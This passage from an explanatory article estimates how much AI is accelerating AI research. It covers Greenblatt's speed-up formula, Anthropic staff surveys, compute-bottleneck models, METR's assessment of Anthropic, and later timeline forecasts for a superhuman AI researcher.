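| 50% | 1.8x | 1.3x | 2x | 1.3x |
| 80% | 3.6x | 1.7x | 5x | 1.9x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 2.0x | 10x | 2.7x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 2.6x | 100x | 8.7x |

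An AI that did 80% of the work instantly would not quite double the pace of progress. Automating the last few percent matters a lot, because people would otherwise spend all their time on that work. The 8.7x figure is rough, since Greenblatt trusts his formula only for speed-ups below about 30x.

Greenblatt wrote the post because Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive. The figure was the median answer in a poll of 130 research employees, who compared their output with what they would produce without AI. Greenblatt took this to mean that, without AI, everyone at the company would have to work four times as fast to get as much done. By his formula, that would make overall progress about 1.75x as fast. He thought the real figure for staff was nearer 1.55x, which would make overall progress only about 1.2x as fast.

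Anthropic also expected that the true gain was somewhat below 4x. People find such questions hard to answer. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. In its own survey of AI users, METR (2026) separates speed from value, because people may do many extra tasks that AI makes quick but that weren't worth doing before.

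The amount of code has the same problem. Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8x as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain. A reader of Kwa's analysis of the figure noted that if half of an engineer's job was other work that had to grow in step with the code, code output could at most double. So either extra code can replace some of that other work, or engineers are now writing a lot of code that is worth less.

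Greenblatt and Anthropic disagreed more sharply about what it would take to double overall progress. Anthropic estimated that staff would need about ten times the gain it had observed, or roughly 40x. Greenblatt's formula requires only about 5.3x. He considered exponents for labour between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The requirement is 21x at 0.3 and 3.7x at 0.7, both well below Anthropic's figure.

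### If experiments need more compute

Greenblatt's formula assumes that faster researchers can always make up for a lack of compute, at least partly. They could choose better experiments, for example, or stop bad ones early. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a stricter possibility, in which labour and compute are harder to substitute:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

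An estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing implies a $\rho$ of −0.4. With that value and no extra compute, even unlimited labour would make methods improve only about six times as fast. If better methods account for two-thirds of progress, overall progress could be at most about four times as fast. That maximum is at the bottom of Greenblatt's median range, and the pace would fall as discoveries got harder. But nobody knows whether AI research resembles manufacturing in this respect.

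Greenblatt and Lifland reply with a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine an AI company with the same total compute as a real one, but far fewer researchers and far less time. If this company would make much less progress, they argue, a company with a vast number of very fast researchers should make much more. The argument is weaker than it looks, because losing labour can reduce progress more than adding labour increases it. In Forethought's formula, making researchers ten times slower cuts progress in methods to about a quarter, while making them ten times faster multiplies it by only 2.4.

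Some discoveries may also need large amounts of compute before they are useful. Epoch AI tested three improvements that don't depend on scale and found that together they had the same effect as using about 3.5x as much compute. Improvements that do depend on scale can be equivalent to 10x to 50x as much compute, or more. If most large gains depend on scale, a huge AI workforce with a fixed supply of chips would miss many of them.

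### Whether progress would keep accelerating

Whether the feedback loop makes progress accelerate depends on its strength. Suppose each 1% improvement in software makes AI researchers good enough to produce a further $r$%. If $r$ is below 1, the total effect is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

The loop doubles the original gain when $r$ is 0.5 and triples it when $r$ is two-thirds. If $r$ is above 1, progress keeps getting faster until something else stops it. Easy discoveries run out over time, which pushes $r$ down.

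Patel expected this to matter a great deal by 2030. He thought ideas like scaling laws would by then seem as easy as the beginnings of mathematics, and AI research would have become as hard as mathematics is today. Greenblatt said Patel could be right, but expected future progress to depend more on complicated infrastructure and good intuitions about experiments than on deep ideas, and neither of them had much evidence for his view.

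Greenblatt's median also requires a lot of discoveries. A company can't get five years' growth in compute within one year, so almost all the progress would have to come from better methods. If methods account for two-thirds of ordinary progress, they would have to improve by 7.5 years' worth, close to the eight years he gave on the podcast. His own example suggests slightly more. He thought that a model trained today with GPT-3's compute would be about as good as the best model of three years ago, somewhat better than GPT-4. So about six years of better methods produced roughly three years' worth of overall progress, and at that rate five years' worth would take ten years of better methods.

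A weaker loop could still have a large effect. In a post of 27 May 2026, Greenblatt argued that full automation would probably speed up progress a lot even if $r$ stayed below 1, because the number of automated researchers would grow with compute, much faster than companies can hire people. In his example from a forecasting model, the loop narrowly fails to sustain itself, but the first year after full automation still brings a little over two years of progress. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator*, a tool he made in response to the post, gives a similar result. With his best guesses, software progress becomes 3.3x as fast, and total progress 2.1x as fast if software accounts for half of it. Whether a year brings two years of progress or five therefore depends largely on the strength of the loop, which nobody has measured well.

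One reader of Greenblatt's post doubted that there would be any speed-up, because current models learn deep skills only when a company trains a new version. They might do all the research and still learn new ideas no faster than people do. Some models recently improved with practice on Earthborne Rangers, which weakens this objection a little, but a board game is much easier to learn than a new field of research.

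### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

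METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Its scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. The 1.4x estimate fits the steady public ECI record better. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. If he is right, outsiders will see it only as the company releases those models.

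METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. It also found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year.

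Readers can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. The doubling is therefore an expert judgement with some public evidence behind it.

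Anthropic was more cautious in public at first, saying in an August document that AI had sped up its research a lot but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document gave a central estimate just below 2x and called exceeding 2x plausible. METR calculated from one of the private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

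Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic warned in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced in an amended filing that it had done so. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not its observations of current models.

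Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Methods are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps 2x to 3x as fast. If labour and compute matter equally for finding new methods, researchers would need to work at the square of that speed, or 4x to 9x. Discoveries also get harder as a company makes them faster, which brings her estimate to about 10x. In the earlier table, a 10x speedup corresponds to AI doing 90% of the work instantly. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12x, but such reports are unreliable, so they only weakly support Cotra's estimate.

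### RL's part in the faster progress

METR had access to data on RL and pretraining, but the published evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. Its comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, when companies introduced reasoning models and rapidly increased RL compute. The doubling is relative to that already fast pace, so continued progress in RL at the same rate wouldn't explain it.

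RL could still have contributed in two ways. It presumably helped make the models good enough at coding and experiments to speed up research, though better pretraining helped with that too. Better RL may also have been one of the other factors in late 2025. Mythos followed soon afterwards, and Greenblatt credited much of its improvement to pretraining.

METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks, which suit RL best. Lorica notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

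Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some recent progress to RL making improvements easier to find, without any extra research effort. If AI's own research contributed less to the speed-up than METR thinks, this effect should get more of the credit. Either way, he thinks the feedback loop looks stronger than before.

He changed his view on compute limits only slightly. The speed-up rules out the strictest limits, under which extra labour would hardly have helped, but compute could still become a limit later. Even on METR's central estimate, Anthropic's methods would be improving only about 2x to 2.5x as fast as before, well below Forethought's ceiling of 6x.

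### Forecasts after METR's report

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. By their definition, AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

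They estimated that AI itself was making progress 1.7x as fast. This is roughly $2^{0.8}$, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Even the most aggressive version of their model in August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only scenarios with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
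| Extending the recent growth in models' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

These dates all depend heavily on information from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Several methods leave out further acceleration, which could make their dates too late, but they also assume recent trends will continue. When the group also required its full model to match a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

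The forecasts also depend on METR's central estimate being about right. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true overall speed-up was 1.3x, in which case the same calculation would put AI's contribution at only about 1.23x. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected between 1.15x and 1.3x for 2026, so the low end of METR's range would have given little reason to change the forecasts.
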